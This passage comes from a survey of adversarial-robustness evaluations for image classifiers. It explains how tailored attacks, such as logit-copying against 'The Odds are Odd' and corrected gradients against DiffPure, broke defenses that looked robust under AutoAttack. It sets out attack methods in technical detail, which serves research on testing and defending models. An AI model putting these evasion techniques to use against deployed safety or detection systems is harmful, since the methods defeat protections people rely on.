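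The designers had also tried to fool the classifier and both checks at once with a four-term loss that is very hard to maximize. The much simpler replacement used ordinary PGD to make an image that the model confidently misclassified, then searched along the straight line back to the original image for a point that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

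### Six recurring themes

Tramèr and colleagues grouped their lessons into six themes. The general rule behind all six is to keep the attack as simple as possible, because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails.

The most common theme, found in seven of the 13 cases, was to attack the whole defense or something very close to it. One defense compresses each picture before classifying it, and its threat model limits how many pixels the attacker may change. The designers tested it with adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, and most stopped working once compressed. But every step of the compression has a usable gradient, so an existing attack could be run on the compression and the classifier together. That attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a model with no defense.

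In a complicated defense, the attacker should look for the part that matters most. For example, one "generative" classifier combined three networks and computed four scores for each class. Only one score differed much between classes, and PGD aimed at that score alone cut accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Tests with random noise also showed that the MNIST model misclassified unaltered pictures 5–10% of the time, which the designers had missed. An attacker could therefore submit the same picture repeatedly until the model misclassified it.

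Often the attacker needs a different objective. Pang and coauthors designed a classifier that turns each image into a list of features $g(x)$ and picks the class whose fixed center $\mu_i$ lies nearest. Its highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which leaves the cross-entropy loss with almost no gradient. Dividing the logits by a constant only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then gave up on cross-entropy and moved the features straight toward each wrong center in turn, by minimizing

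$$\|g(x')-\mu_i\|_2^2 .$$

Accuracy fell below 0.5%.

The objective must also be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always makes a stronger attack. One defense adds a detector for each class to an ordinary classifier and rejects an image if the predicted class's detector gives it a low score. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes. Suppose the classifier labels a cat as a dog, but the truck detector has the highest score of the wrong classes. The attack then uses up its allowed change raising the truck score, even though the defense checks only the dog score. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one target class at a time and raised only that class's detector score. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

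Even with a good loss, the search can stop too early. One defense, an ensemble of networks trained to disagree with each other about the wrong classes, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% against changes of up to 0.01 (about 2.5 color levels). That figure came from running PGD for only ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three random starts. A different attack, which starts from a heavily distorted picture and works back toward the original, cut it to 5%, and repeating that attack cut it to 0%. These were all ordinary tests, done properly, and none depended on how the defense works.

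The sixth theme covers defenses combined with adversarial training. If the attack used in training is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks. ME-Net deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. Its designers used BPDA to get past the reconstruction, but they didn't average the gradient over many random deletions. Averaging over 40 deletions lowered the adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack from 50% to 32%. The same network keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust.

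### The results on 13 defenses

Eight of the 13 results can be expressed as robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Limit | Accuracy before | Accuracy under tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50.7% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble trained to disagree | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Nearest-center classifier | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
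| EMPIR, an ensemble of low- and full-precision networks | 0.031 | 13.5% (at 0.1) | 1.5% |
| Mixup inference, which blends each picture with others | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Classifier with one detector per class | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |

Mixup inference contributed little to the highest figure in the last column, because it was running on top of an adversarially trained network that had 42.5% accuracy on its own. The EMPIR comparison understates the drop, because the original evaluation allowed the attacker a change about three times as large as the tailored attack did.

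The other five defenses did just as badly: the compression defense, the generative classifier, the detector with two checks, a detector called "The Odds are Odd", and a detector for speech recognition. The speech detector transcribes the opening part of a recording separately and compares that transcript with one of the whole recording. Its designers had tried an attack much like the right one, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on how much noise it could add. Enough noise will always ruin a recording, so there had to be a mistake somewhere, though Tramèr and colleagues couldn't find it without the designers' attack code. Their own version of the attack succeeded every time, with a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a system with no detector.

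Tramèr and colleagues credit nearly all of the 13 papers with a tailored attack. That is slightly generous, since they write in their own case notes that the papers on the compression defense, the nearest-center classifier and EMPIR had no explicit test of this kind. But most of the designers had tried a tailored attack, often by reusing one that had broken an older defense. The designers of 12 of the 13 defenses confirmed that the new attacks by Tramèr and colleagues worked, and those of the other never replied.

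### k-Winners-Take-All: a useful direction without a useful gradient

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to destroy the gradient. Eliminating adversarial examples seemed so difficult that they asked whether a network could make them hard to find. A neural network passes each layer's output through an activation function. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. k-Winners-Take-All, or k-WTA, instead keeps only the $k$ largest values in the layer. In the most robust version, $k$ was a tenth of the layer's size.

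Suppose a layer outputs (0.9, 0.500, 0.490, 0.1) and $k$ is 2. The next layer receives (0.9, 0.500, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image turns the output into (0.9, 0.494, 0.496, 0.1), the next layer receives (0.9, 0, 0.496, 0). A neuron there that weights the first three values by 1, 2 and −3 jumps from 1.9 to about −0.59. Such jumps then cause more jumps in later layers. Xiao and colleagues proved that the wider a single layer with random weights is, the smaller the change needed to alter which values survive. Their theorem describes how close together the jumps are and doesn't rule out adversarial examples.

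They also argued that BPDA would fail, because they knew of no smooth replacement for k-WTA and any approximation would be needed in every layer, so the errors would accumulate. In their tests on a ResNet-18, a common image network, k-WTA raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 13.1% after normal training and from 43.6% to 50.7% after adversarial training. To check for gradient masking, they computed adversarial examples on an independently trained copy of the network and tried them on the original. These examples worked less well than the gradient attacks, which they took as a sign that the gradients were not masked.

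Tramèr and colleagues thought this check was too weak, because two networks with the same design can be very different internally. Xiao and colleagues had not tried any attack that queries the defended model directly and works from its outputs. Their gradient attacks also ran for only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts.

Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest while changing an image by at most 0.1% in a random direction. The gap stayed roughly level, jumped, and stayed level again. The gradient gives the local slope on each plateau, but the attacker needs to know which direction leads to plateaus with a higher loss.

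An attacker can find that out by comparing the loss at points far enough apart to lie on different plateaus. A standard estimate draws $m$ random changes $\delta_j$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and computes

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{2m\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big]\,\delta_j .$$

The estimate shifts toward $\delta_j$ if the loss is higher at $x+\delta_j$ than at $x-\delta_j$, and away from it otherwise. With many draws, the estimate approaches the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss, which has no jumps.

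Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random points for each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image, with $\sigma$ equal to the full limit of 8/255. They explain the attack in terms of differences like these, but the formula in their paper averages the gradients at the sampled points, which would still miss the jumps. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on the normally trained network and 0.16% on the adversarially trained one, so k-WTA had removed almost all the robustness that adversarial training provides.

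The tailored attack's 0.16% was measured on a ResNet-18, whereas the k-WTA network listed on RobustBench is a DenseNet-121. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy at a limit of 0.031, but RobustBench lists it at 18.50% under AutoAttack and at most 7.40% overall. When Croce and Hein attacked it, FAB didn't fool it on any image, and the better of the two APGD attacks left 32.34% accuracy. Square Attack left 20.44% in its usual form, and 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when run with ten restarts of 10,000 queries each. The limits for the two networks are practically the same, and both networks lost most of their apparent robustness.

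### "The Odds are Odd": when the attacker needs a new goal

When a defense includes a detector, an attack succeeds only if it fools the classifier and avoids detection. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, based their detector on the observation that adding random noise to an adversarial example tends to shift the logits back toward the correct class.

Let $y$ be the class the model predicts for an image $x$, and let $m_i(x)=z_y(x)-z_i(x)$ be its lead over another class $i$. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the detector computes how much of this lead disappears on average under random noise $\delta$:

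$$S_i(x)=m_i(x)-\mathbb{E}_\delta\,[\,m_i(x+\delta)\,].$$

The defense rejects the image if $S_i$ exceeds a threshold for any class $i$. On CIFAR-10, with a large network and the 8/255 limit, it caught 99.1% of the images that PGD had altered and rejected 0.2% of natural ones.

Roth and colleagues then tested their detector against an attacker who knew about it. They averaged each PGD step over 100 noisy copies of the image, as Carlini and Wagner had done against an earlier randomized detector, so that the model would still give the wrong answer when noise was added. The detector still caught 71.4% of the altered images, with 4.5% false alarms, and they concluded that even an attacker who knew about it couldn't evade it.

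Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing obviously wrong with this test, so they analyzed its formula. Some invented numbers illustrate what they found. Say a natural image has a lead of 10, which noise reduces to 9, so $S_i$ is 1, and say the threshold is 3. PGD pushes the wrong class as far ahead as it can, perhaps to a lead of 40 that noise cuts to 25. $S_i$ is then 15, and the detector rejects the image. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops at a lead of 0.1. Noise turns that into a deficit of 5, so $S_i$ is 5.1 and the detector rejects this image too. If PGD averages over noise, its lead of 40 might fall only to 35. The wrong answer is then robust to noise, but the model is still far too confident in it, so $S_i$ is 5 and the detector still rejects the image.

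What the attacker needs is an image with an ordinary lead that shrinks by an ordinary amount. Tramèr and colleagues took a natural image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to copy its logits, minimizing

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered images. A slower version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise caught 10%. Averaging the attack's new objective over random noise reduced detection to 0%, so the detector flagged altered images less often than natural ones.

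Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently developed nearly the same attack. They copied the average logits of a class, with and without noise, instead of those of a single image. On another network, with 5% false alarms allowed, the detector caught at most 2.2% of their images, compared with 49% to 88%, depending on the noise level, when they used the attack its designers had recommended. Since two teams got similar results independently, a quirk of one implementation is unlikely to be the cause.

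Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the detector. A new detector trained on images from their attack caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% after they aimed the attack at the new detector. Another detector, put through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, ended up catching 2.9%. They concluded that no detector can work from logits alone, but a few failed repairs can't prove that. All these attacks were also on normally trained classifiers. Copying another image's logits is much harder on an adversarially trained classifier, and Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work on one.

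### Would AutoAttack have been enough?

Four of the 13 defenses also appear in the study by Croce and Hein. In each cell below, the figure before the arrow is the accuracy before the new attack.

| Defense | AutoAttack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | 52.4% → 18.50% (DenseNet-121, limit 0.031) | 50.7% → 0.16% (ResNet-18, limit 8/255) |
| Nearest-center classifier | 31.4% → 0% (limit 8/255) | 24% → under 0.5% (limit 0.031) |
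| Ensemble trained to disagree | 30.4% → 0% (limit 0.02) | 48.4% → 0% (limit 0.01) |
| ME-Net, normal training | 40.8% → 18.2% (limit 8/255) | 35% → 15% (limit 8/255) |
| ME-Net, adversarial training | 52.8% → 26.3% (limit 8/255) | 50% → 32% (limit 8/255) |

The suite would have been enough for the nearest-center classifier. The two teams started from different figures, so they may not have attacked the same network, but both reduced accuracy to zero or close to it. For the ensemble, AutoAttack was allowed to change each image twice as much, which makes its 0% easier to reach. It would probably have done well at the smaller limit too, since the tailored attack on the ensemble was mostly PGD with better settings.

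Neither the tailored attack nor AutoAttack is clearly stronger against ME-Net. The tailored attack reduced accuracy further on the normally trained version, while AutoAttack reduced it further on the adversarially trained one. Differences of a few points mean little, because ME-Net can reconstruct pictures in several ways and Croce and Hein don't specify which they tested. They also adjusted AutoAttack for randomized models, so the version they used was not quite the standard suite.

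k-WTA is the one case where AutoAttack clearly fell short. It was good enough to refute the designers' claim of 52.4%, but a tester who took 18.50% as the network's real robustness would have been badly wrong. Tramèr and colleagues say that AutoAttack only partly broke two of the shared defenses that they had broken completely. In the published figures, k-WTA is the only clear example.

AutoAttack would have needed changes to test six of the other nine defenses. Five of them reject or flag suspicious inputs, and AutoAttack only counts wrong answers. The sixth is the compression defense, with its limit on the number of changed pixels, a limit Croce and Hein didn't use. They didn't test the remaining three, which are Mixup inference, EMPIR and the ensemble with error-correcting codes.

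None of the six themes applied to more than seven of the 13 defenses, which fits the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues that tailored attacks can't be automated. They also warned against using their own attacks as templates, because for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it and still isn't robust. This informal rule applies to AutoAttack and to any tailored attack that people reuse unchanged, but it doesn't show that only a person could devise the next attack.

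## Which defenses passed a standard suite and were broken later?

AutoAttack soon became the usual test for new defenses. DiffPure, Ensemble Everything Everywhere and a family of defenses with dummy classes all scored well against it, but later attacks lowered most of their CIFAR-10 scores by more than 20 points. Several other well-known failures are weaker evidence about AutoAttack, because the designers ran it on the wrong network or did not run it at all.

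### Nine test-time defenses

A test-time defense runs extra computation on each input before the model answers. Some of these defenses clean the image, and others adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) and found that the published figures for all nine were too high. Five of the nine were built around an adversarially trained network, and none of those five did better than the network alone, though they required from twice to about 400 times as much computation per image.

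One of the five is SODEF, by Kang and coauthors. It adds a neural ODE layer, which is defined by a differential equation, chosen here so that small disturbances die out. The underlying network, trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, had 53.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Kang and coauthors reported 57.76% with the new layer.

The original SODEF evaluation ran AutoAttack directly on the complete defense, and also ran it on the TRADES network and fed the resulting images to SODEF. The second method is a transfer attack, and AutoAttack is badly suited to it. AutoAttack returns the original image if it fails to fool the network or if the network was already wrong. In the re-test, TRADES withstood AutoAttack on 53.9% of 1,000 images, so more than half of the "attack" images that reached SODEF were unaltered. The altered images were weak too, because AutoAttack doesn't push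 an image further once the network gets it wrong. Such an image may lie only just across the decision boundary, and a slightly different network can easily classify it correctly.

Croce and colleagues repeated this transfer test and measured 60.9% accuracy. They then ran APGD on the TRADES network with three losses and kept the altered images even when they had not fooled that network. SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below that of TRADES alone.

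The direct attack had a different fault, in how it computed gradients through the new layer. Kang and coauthors used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation instead of retracing the original computation, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) retraced the computation and gave those gradients to AutoAttack, which left SODEF with 49.28% robust accuracy. So the suite could break this defense once it had the right gradients. The overrated neural ODE model on the RobustBench leaderboard is a larger version of the same design.

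Two more of the nine had the same problem with returned images. Mao and coauthors clean each image by making it consistent with several transformed copies of itself. They reported accuracy of 67.79% under AutoAttack, 64.64% under PGD and 63.83% under another single attack, with all the attacks transferred from the undefended network. AutoAttack is a suite of four attacks and should not do worse than plain PGD, but it did here because it returned unaltered images. The re-test gave 58.4% with the defense and 59.4% without it, although it processed images in batches of 50 instead of 512, which may have weakened the defense. Wu and coauthors also found PGD stronger than AutoAttack against their defense, HD. In the re-test, accuracy on three networks was 61.0%, 59.2% and 45.2% with HD, and 63.0%, 59.2% and 45.0% without it. With 1,000 test images, it's safer to say that HD made no difference than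 that it did harm.

The anti-adversary defense of Alfarra and coauthors shows how masking can disable attacks that never compute a gradient. The defense takes the network's own answer and alters the image in two steps to make the network more confident in it, which can't correct a wrong answer. The network becomes so confident almost everywhere that the loss goes flat, leaving PGD with little gradient to follow. This also hinders Square Attack because it works from the output scores.

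Alfarra and coauthors reported 79.2% accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that sees only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image, and accuracy fell to 66.6% both with and without the defense. A transfer attack from the undefended network left 63.7% in both cases, and the designers had noted that transfer would get around the defense. They had also tried label-only attacks, but measured 86.0% with and without the defense, compared with 88.0% on unaltered images. An attack that lowers an undefended network's accuracy by only two points has probably been set up wrongly or stopped too early.

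The fifth defense, AID-purifier, alters each image until a second network no longer flags it as suspicious. The original evaluation relied mainly on transferred attacks and reported 52.65% accuracy under attack. An attack on the complete defense reduced accuracy to 43.8%, compared with 49.3% for the attacked classifier without the defense.

The other four defenses started from networks with little or no robustness, and most of them had hardly any after the re-test:

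- A purifier by Shi and coauthors had a published figure of 51.02%, from a one-step attack transferred from the undefended network. APGD with BPDA reduced it to 3.7%, using gradients averaged over the intermediate images that the purifier produces.
- Chen and coauthors correct the signals inside the network as an image passes through. They argued that a tailored attack was infeasible. In a reproduction with a limit of 2/255, their original test gave 34.5%, and APGD with BPDA gave 5.6%.
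- ATLD+, by Qian and coauthors, went from 65.07% to 12.6%. The designers had tested it with attacks transferred from other networks.
- ADP, by Yoon and coauthors, adds noise to the image and removes it with a generative model. Its designers approximated the gradient with BPDA, although every step had a usable one, and reported 69.71%. APGD with the real gradient, averaged over 200 random draws, gave 33.7%.

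None of these four figures came from running AutoAttack directly on the complete defense. ADP would have looked good under that test. Lee and Kim later measured 59.53% for it under AutoAttack, compared with 33.48% under PGD with EOT.

The best attack varied between defenses, although nearly all the attacks' components were already known. Croce and colleagues therefore published recommendations instead of a standard test. They advise testers to transfer failed attack attempts as well as successful ones, and to use several black-box attacks to check that the defense is more robust than the network it is built on.

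### DiffPure: correct attacks with poor gradients

The designers of DiffPure tested it much more carefully. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, clean each image with a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn random noise into pictures in many small steps. DiffPure first buries the attacker's changes in noise. For an altered image $x_a$ and random noise $\epsilon$, it computes

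$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon .$$

With the settings for CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ is about 0.9, and the typical size of the noise is about five times the largest change the 8/255 limit allows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Too little noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, while too much may cause the diffusion model to turn an image of a cat into one of a dog.

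Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with both the standard AutoAttack and its version for randomized models, averaged over 20 draws, and reported the lower accuracy. On 512 images, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 70.64%. The best adversarially trained model of the same architecture, without extra data, had 65.24%.

The weak point in DiffPure's original evaluation was the gradient. Differentiating through 100 denoising steps requires storing the intermediate results of 100 network runs, which takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead. Lee and Kim replaced the 100 steps with a shorter chain that removes the same amount of noise, and differentiated through that. This gives the gradient of a slightly different process, but it made the attack much stronger. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with EOT was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the new ones.

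With the same improved gradients, AutoAttack still left robust accuracy at 63.60%, almost 17 points higher than PGD with EOT did. Lee and Kim therefore advised against using AutoAttack to test diffusion-based defenses. *DiffAttack* (2023) added a loss on the partly denoised images and reduced robust accuracy to 46.88%. With a larger classifier, it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 71.29% to 45.31%.

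Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors in the gradient code of earlier attacks. In one case, rounding made the backward pass run the diffusion model at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Earlier attackers had also averaged over too few random draws. With these errors corrected, an attack of only ten steps left DiffPure at 48.05%. Three teams that computed gradients in different ways thus got results between 46% and 49%, provided that the tester purifies the final image only once.

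Suppose DiffPure classifies an altered image correctly in 90% of its random runs. A test that purifies the image once will usually record a failed attack, but an attacker who submits the same image ten times has a 65% chance ($1-0.9^{10}$) of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out in *DiffHammer* that a single run underestimates the risk from resubmitted images.

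Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure using AutoAttack with exact gradients. When they counted an image as broken if any of ten purifications failed, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.19%. A stronger form of the defense, which purifies each image ten times and takes a majority vote, kept 39.45%. The lower figure applies to a spam filter that anyone can query repeatedly, but it understates the robustness of a system that accepts each image once.

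The results of Kassis and colleagues also complicate the case against AutoAttack. They gave the same exact gradients to AutoAttack and to attacks designed for diffusion defenses. Against DiffPure with a majority vote, the attack from *DiffHammer* reduced robust accuracy to 38.28%, beating AutoAttack by only three images out of 256. Against GDMP, a related purifier, it reduced robust accuracy to 25.39%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 16.8%. Wang and colleagues had argued that averaging gradients over many purifications misleads an attack because the gradients conflict. Kassis and colleagues reply that correct gradients make such special methods unnecessary. It remains unclear whether AutoAttack or PGD is the better choice, since this study and Lee and Kim's computed gradients and counted successes differently.

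MimicDiffusion's evaluation had the most extreme error of this kind. The defense generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, so every gradient that an attacker needs passes through the guidance. Standard software omits those gradients unless the tester enables them. The designers' attacks therefore had almost no gradients to use, and the designers reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. With the missing gradients restored, accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.78% by majority vote, and 2.73% if a single failure among 128 purifications counts as a successful attack.

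Kassis and colleagues later designed an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighboring pixels, and it left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy even under majority vote. The attack follows a different threat model, which limits how different the picture looks by a perceptual measure rather than how far each pixel may move, so the result doesn't show that the earlier 8/255 figures were wrong. *TARO* (2026) confirms that the attack reduces a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy, and proposes a new purifier that resists it much better. But the attack was designed for older purifiers, so this test was not tailored to the new one.

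Researchers know about these problems and still use the suite. According to *ADBM* (2024), earlier tests of DiffPure were insufficient, and a reliable test takes a lot of compute but is worth running. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) says that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses, but uses it with full gradients so that the results can be compared with those for adversarial training.

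### Ensemble Everything Everywhere: an error on the attacker's side

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan designed Ensemble Everything Everywhere in 2024. It shows the network several noisy copies of the picture at different resolutions and takes predictions from many of the network's layers instead of just the last. CrossMax, the rule that combines these predictions, rescales the scores so that no single layer can dominate. It then gives each class a middle-ranked score from among the layers instead of the average, so an attacker who fools one layer should gain little.

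The designers reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with no adversarial training. When they attacked the model, the changes to the images looked to a human like the target class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce changes that look like noise. This suggested that the model relied on the same features as people.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that both CrossMax and the random noise masked the gradients. CrossMax uses a middling score across layers, which depends on only a few layers at a time, and a small change to the image can change which layers those are. The versions they studied had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. Their tailored attack reduced these to 11% and 14%.

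Their first version wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, tried to reproduce the attack and found that it broke the 8/255 limit. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round started from the altered image of the round before, and the code applied the limit to the distance from that image instead of from the original, so the changes could add up. In Fort's replication, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and about 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, enough to cover most of the picture with noise. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, and 11% and 14% are their corrected figures.

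Fort also ran a properly limited attack on a stronger version of the model, which uses all 54 layers, and reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He considers that meaningful robustness but concedes that the defense is somewhat vulnerable. If the true value is near 20%, it is far below AutoAttack's 48%. Fort and the attackers disagree about how much robustness is left, but neither side's tailored attack supports the AutoAttack figure.

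Fort also objects that some successful attacks may not be errors. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered pictures and a short list of classes. Most people labeled the altered house a road, as the model did, and the altered sea a mountain. If a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, then counting every changed answer as a failure understates the model's robustness. But two pictures and a short list of classes can't show how often this happens, and it would have to happen on about a third of CIFAR-100 images to explain the drop from 47.9% to 14%.

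### Dummy classes and CLIP: when the attack has the wrong goal

AutoAttack can overestimate a defense's robustness, even when the gradients are good, if its objective doesn't harm the defense. DUCAT exploits this by adding a dummy class for each of a classifier's $K$ classes, for $2K$ outputs in total, so "cat" is paired with "dummy cat". The network learns to label ordinary cat images "cat" and altered ones "dummy cat", and the defense then converts "dummy cat" back to "cat".

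Standard attacks try to make the logit of the correct class $y$ lower than some other logit:

$$z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i<0 .$$

The easiest way to do this is usually to raise the logit of dummy cat, because the network learned in training to move altered cats there. Say the logits are 5 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 2 for dog, and the attack changes them to 3, 6 and 2. It has met its goal, yet the defense still reports "cat". To do real damage, an attacker must get some other class above both:

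$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i<0 .$$

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack for this second goal. It adds a loss for the real class and a loss for its dummy, weighted by $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, where

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}} .$$

With $c=2$, close to the best value found, and cat one point ahead of dummy cat, 88% of the weight goes to cat. If the attack pushes cat down and dummy cat takes the lead, most of the weight moves to dummy cat, so the attack keeps working against whichever of the two is ahead. DAWA also divides the logits by the gap between the two highest, which prevents the vanishing gradients that the DLR loss was designed to avoid.

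On CIFAR-10, DUCAT's accuracy was 58.61% after 4,900 iterations of AutoAttack. DAWA lowered it to 32.01% in 100 iterations, and to 29.52% in 1,000 when it also targeted particular wrong classes. DAWA took three iterations to push accuracy below AutoAttack's final result. Yu and colleagues also tested DUCAT with two other kinds of adversarial training. Accuracy was 57.18% under AutoAttack and 31.32% under DAWA for one, and 50.18% and 39.83% for the other. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack overestimated the three models' accuracy by between 10 and 15 points. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different values for the first model, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under DAWA, but the gap is about the same.

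Some of this failure may come from how testers connect the suite to the defense. A tester could merge each class with its dummy first, so that AutoAttack receives only $K$ scores and optimizes the right objective. Yu and colleagues argue that attacking the merged output is not enough. But they give one AutoAttack figure per model, so their results don't show how much merging would help.

A similar weakness turned up in defenses for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. CLIP can sort images into classes that it knows only by name, and retraining it to be robust tends to damage that ability, so designers have tried to protect it at test time. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes an early attempt. CLIP turns each picture $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, and the defense looks for a small change $\delta$, up to 4/255, that moves this list as far as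 possible from where it was:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 .$$

The idea is to attack the attacked picture and so drive it away from the wrong answer.

In 2026, *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* re-tested six recent test-time defenses for CLIP and found that they failed under basic tailored attacks. All six compute a measurement that is supposed to differ between clean and altered images, then use it to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's answer. An attack called CLIP-MAD produces altered images that don't show this difference. It doesn't need the full gradient of the defense, and it markedly lowered robustness across 13 datasets. The detector in *The Odds are Odd* (2019) also relied on altered images always differing from clean ones on one particular measurement, and it failed in the same way. These CLIP results are strong evidence against the defenses, but we can conclude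 little from them about AutoAttack.

### Five causes of inflated figures

The table gives the figures before and after re-testing, for CIFAR-10 and the 8/255 limit unless noted. The column for the network alone has entries only where the re-test measured it.

| Defense | Designers' test | Reported | Re-tested | Network alone | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | AutoAttack, direct and transferred | 57.76% | 52.2%, later 49.28% | 53.9% | misuse, poor gradients |
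| HD | mostly transferred attacks | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | misuse |
| Mao and coauthors | AutoAttack and others, transferred | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | misuse |
| AID-purifier | mostly transferred attacks | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | misuse |
| Anti-adversary | several attacks, none transferred | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | masked gradients |
| ATLD+ | transferred attacks | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | masked gradients, misuse |
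| Chen and coauthors (limit 2/255) | PGD on the network alone | 34.5% (reproduced) | 5.6% | 0.0% | misuse |
| Shi and coauthors | one-step attack, transferred | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | misuse |
| ADP | PGD with BPDA and EOT | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | poor gradients, randomness |
| DiffPure | both versions of AutoAttack | 70.64% | 46.84% | | poor gradients, randomness |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% | | poor gradients, randomness |
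| MimicDiffusion | attacks with gradients missing | 92.67% | 25.78% (majority vote) | | poor gradients, randomness |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | AutoAttack | 61.8% | 11% | | masked gradients, randomness |
| The same, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 47.9% | 14% | | masked gradients, randomness |
| DUCAT | AutoAttack | 58.61% | 29.52% | | wrong attack goal |
| DUCAT, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 25.20% | 10.55% | | wrong attack goal |

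Misuse of the suite is the most common cause and the easiest to prevent. In each of these cases, the designers relied on images made to attack a network without the defense, so they learned little about how the defense would perform against an attacker who knows about it. A test program could prevent this by requiring every attack to run on the complete system, including the defense.

Masked gradients and poorly computed gradients look the same in the results but need different fixes. The anti-adversary defense flattens the loss, and a tester has to get around that. DiffPure has usable gradients that are hard to compute. Better software solves much of that problem, and AutoAttack then works fairly well.

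Randomness alone doesn't always defeat the suite. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) tested groups of different networks, with one picked at random to answer each query. Plain PGD without averaging did poorly against them, but AutoAttack was very effective. Randomness interfered more with attacks on the diffusion defenses, where each gradient also takes a lot of compute, so testers can take only a few random samples.

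Attacks that pursue the wrong goal are the most worrying cause of these false passes for anyone who relies on a fixed suite, because neither better gradients nor more computation will fix them. Somebody has to work out how the defense turns its outputs into an answer.

### How often does a good score mislead?

The table does not show that AutoAttack is usually wrong, because people who try to break defenses choose ones that look breakable. Suppose 200 defenses pass the suite and 20 of them are badly overrated. If researchers pick 15 with odd results or an implausible mechanism and break 14, they succeed 93% of the time, although only 10% of the defenses were bad. Researchers who fail to break a sound defense may also never publish the attempt.

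The nine test-time defenses are less affected by this bias, because Croce and colleagues wanted a representative variety of recent designs. All nine had inflated figures, which is a bad record for defenses of that type. But that record mostly reflects how designers tested their defenses, not how accurate AutoAttack is, because few of the figures came from running the suite directly on the complete defense.

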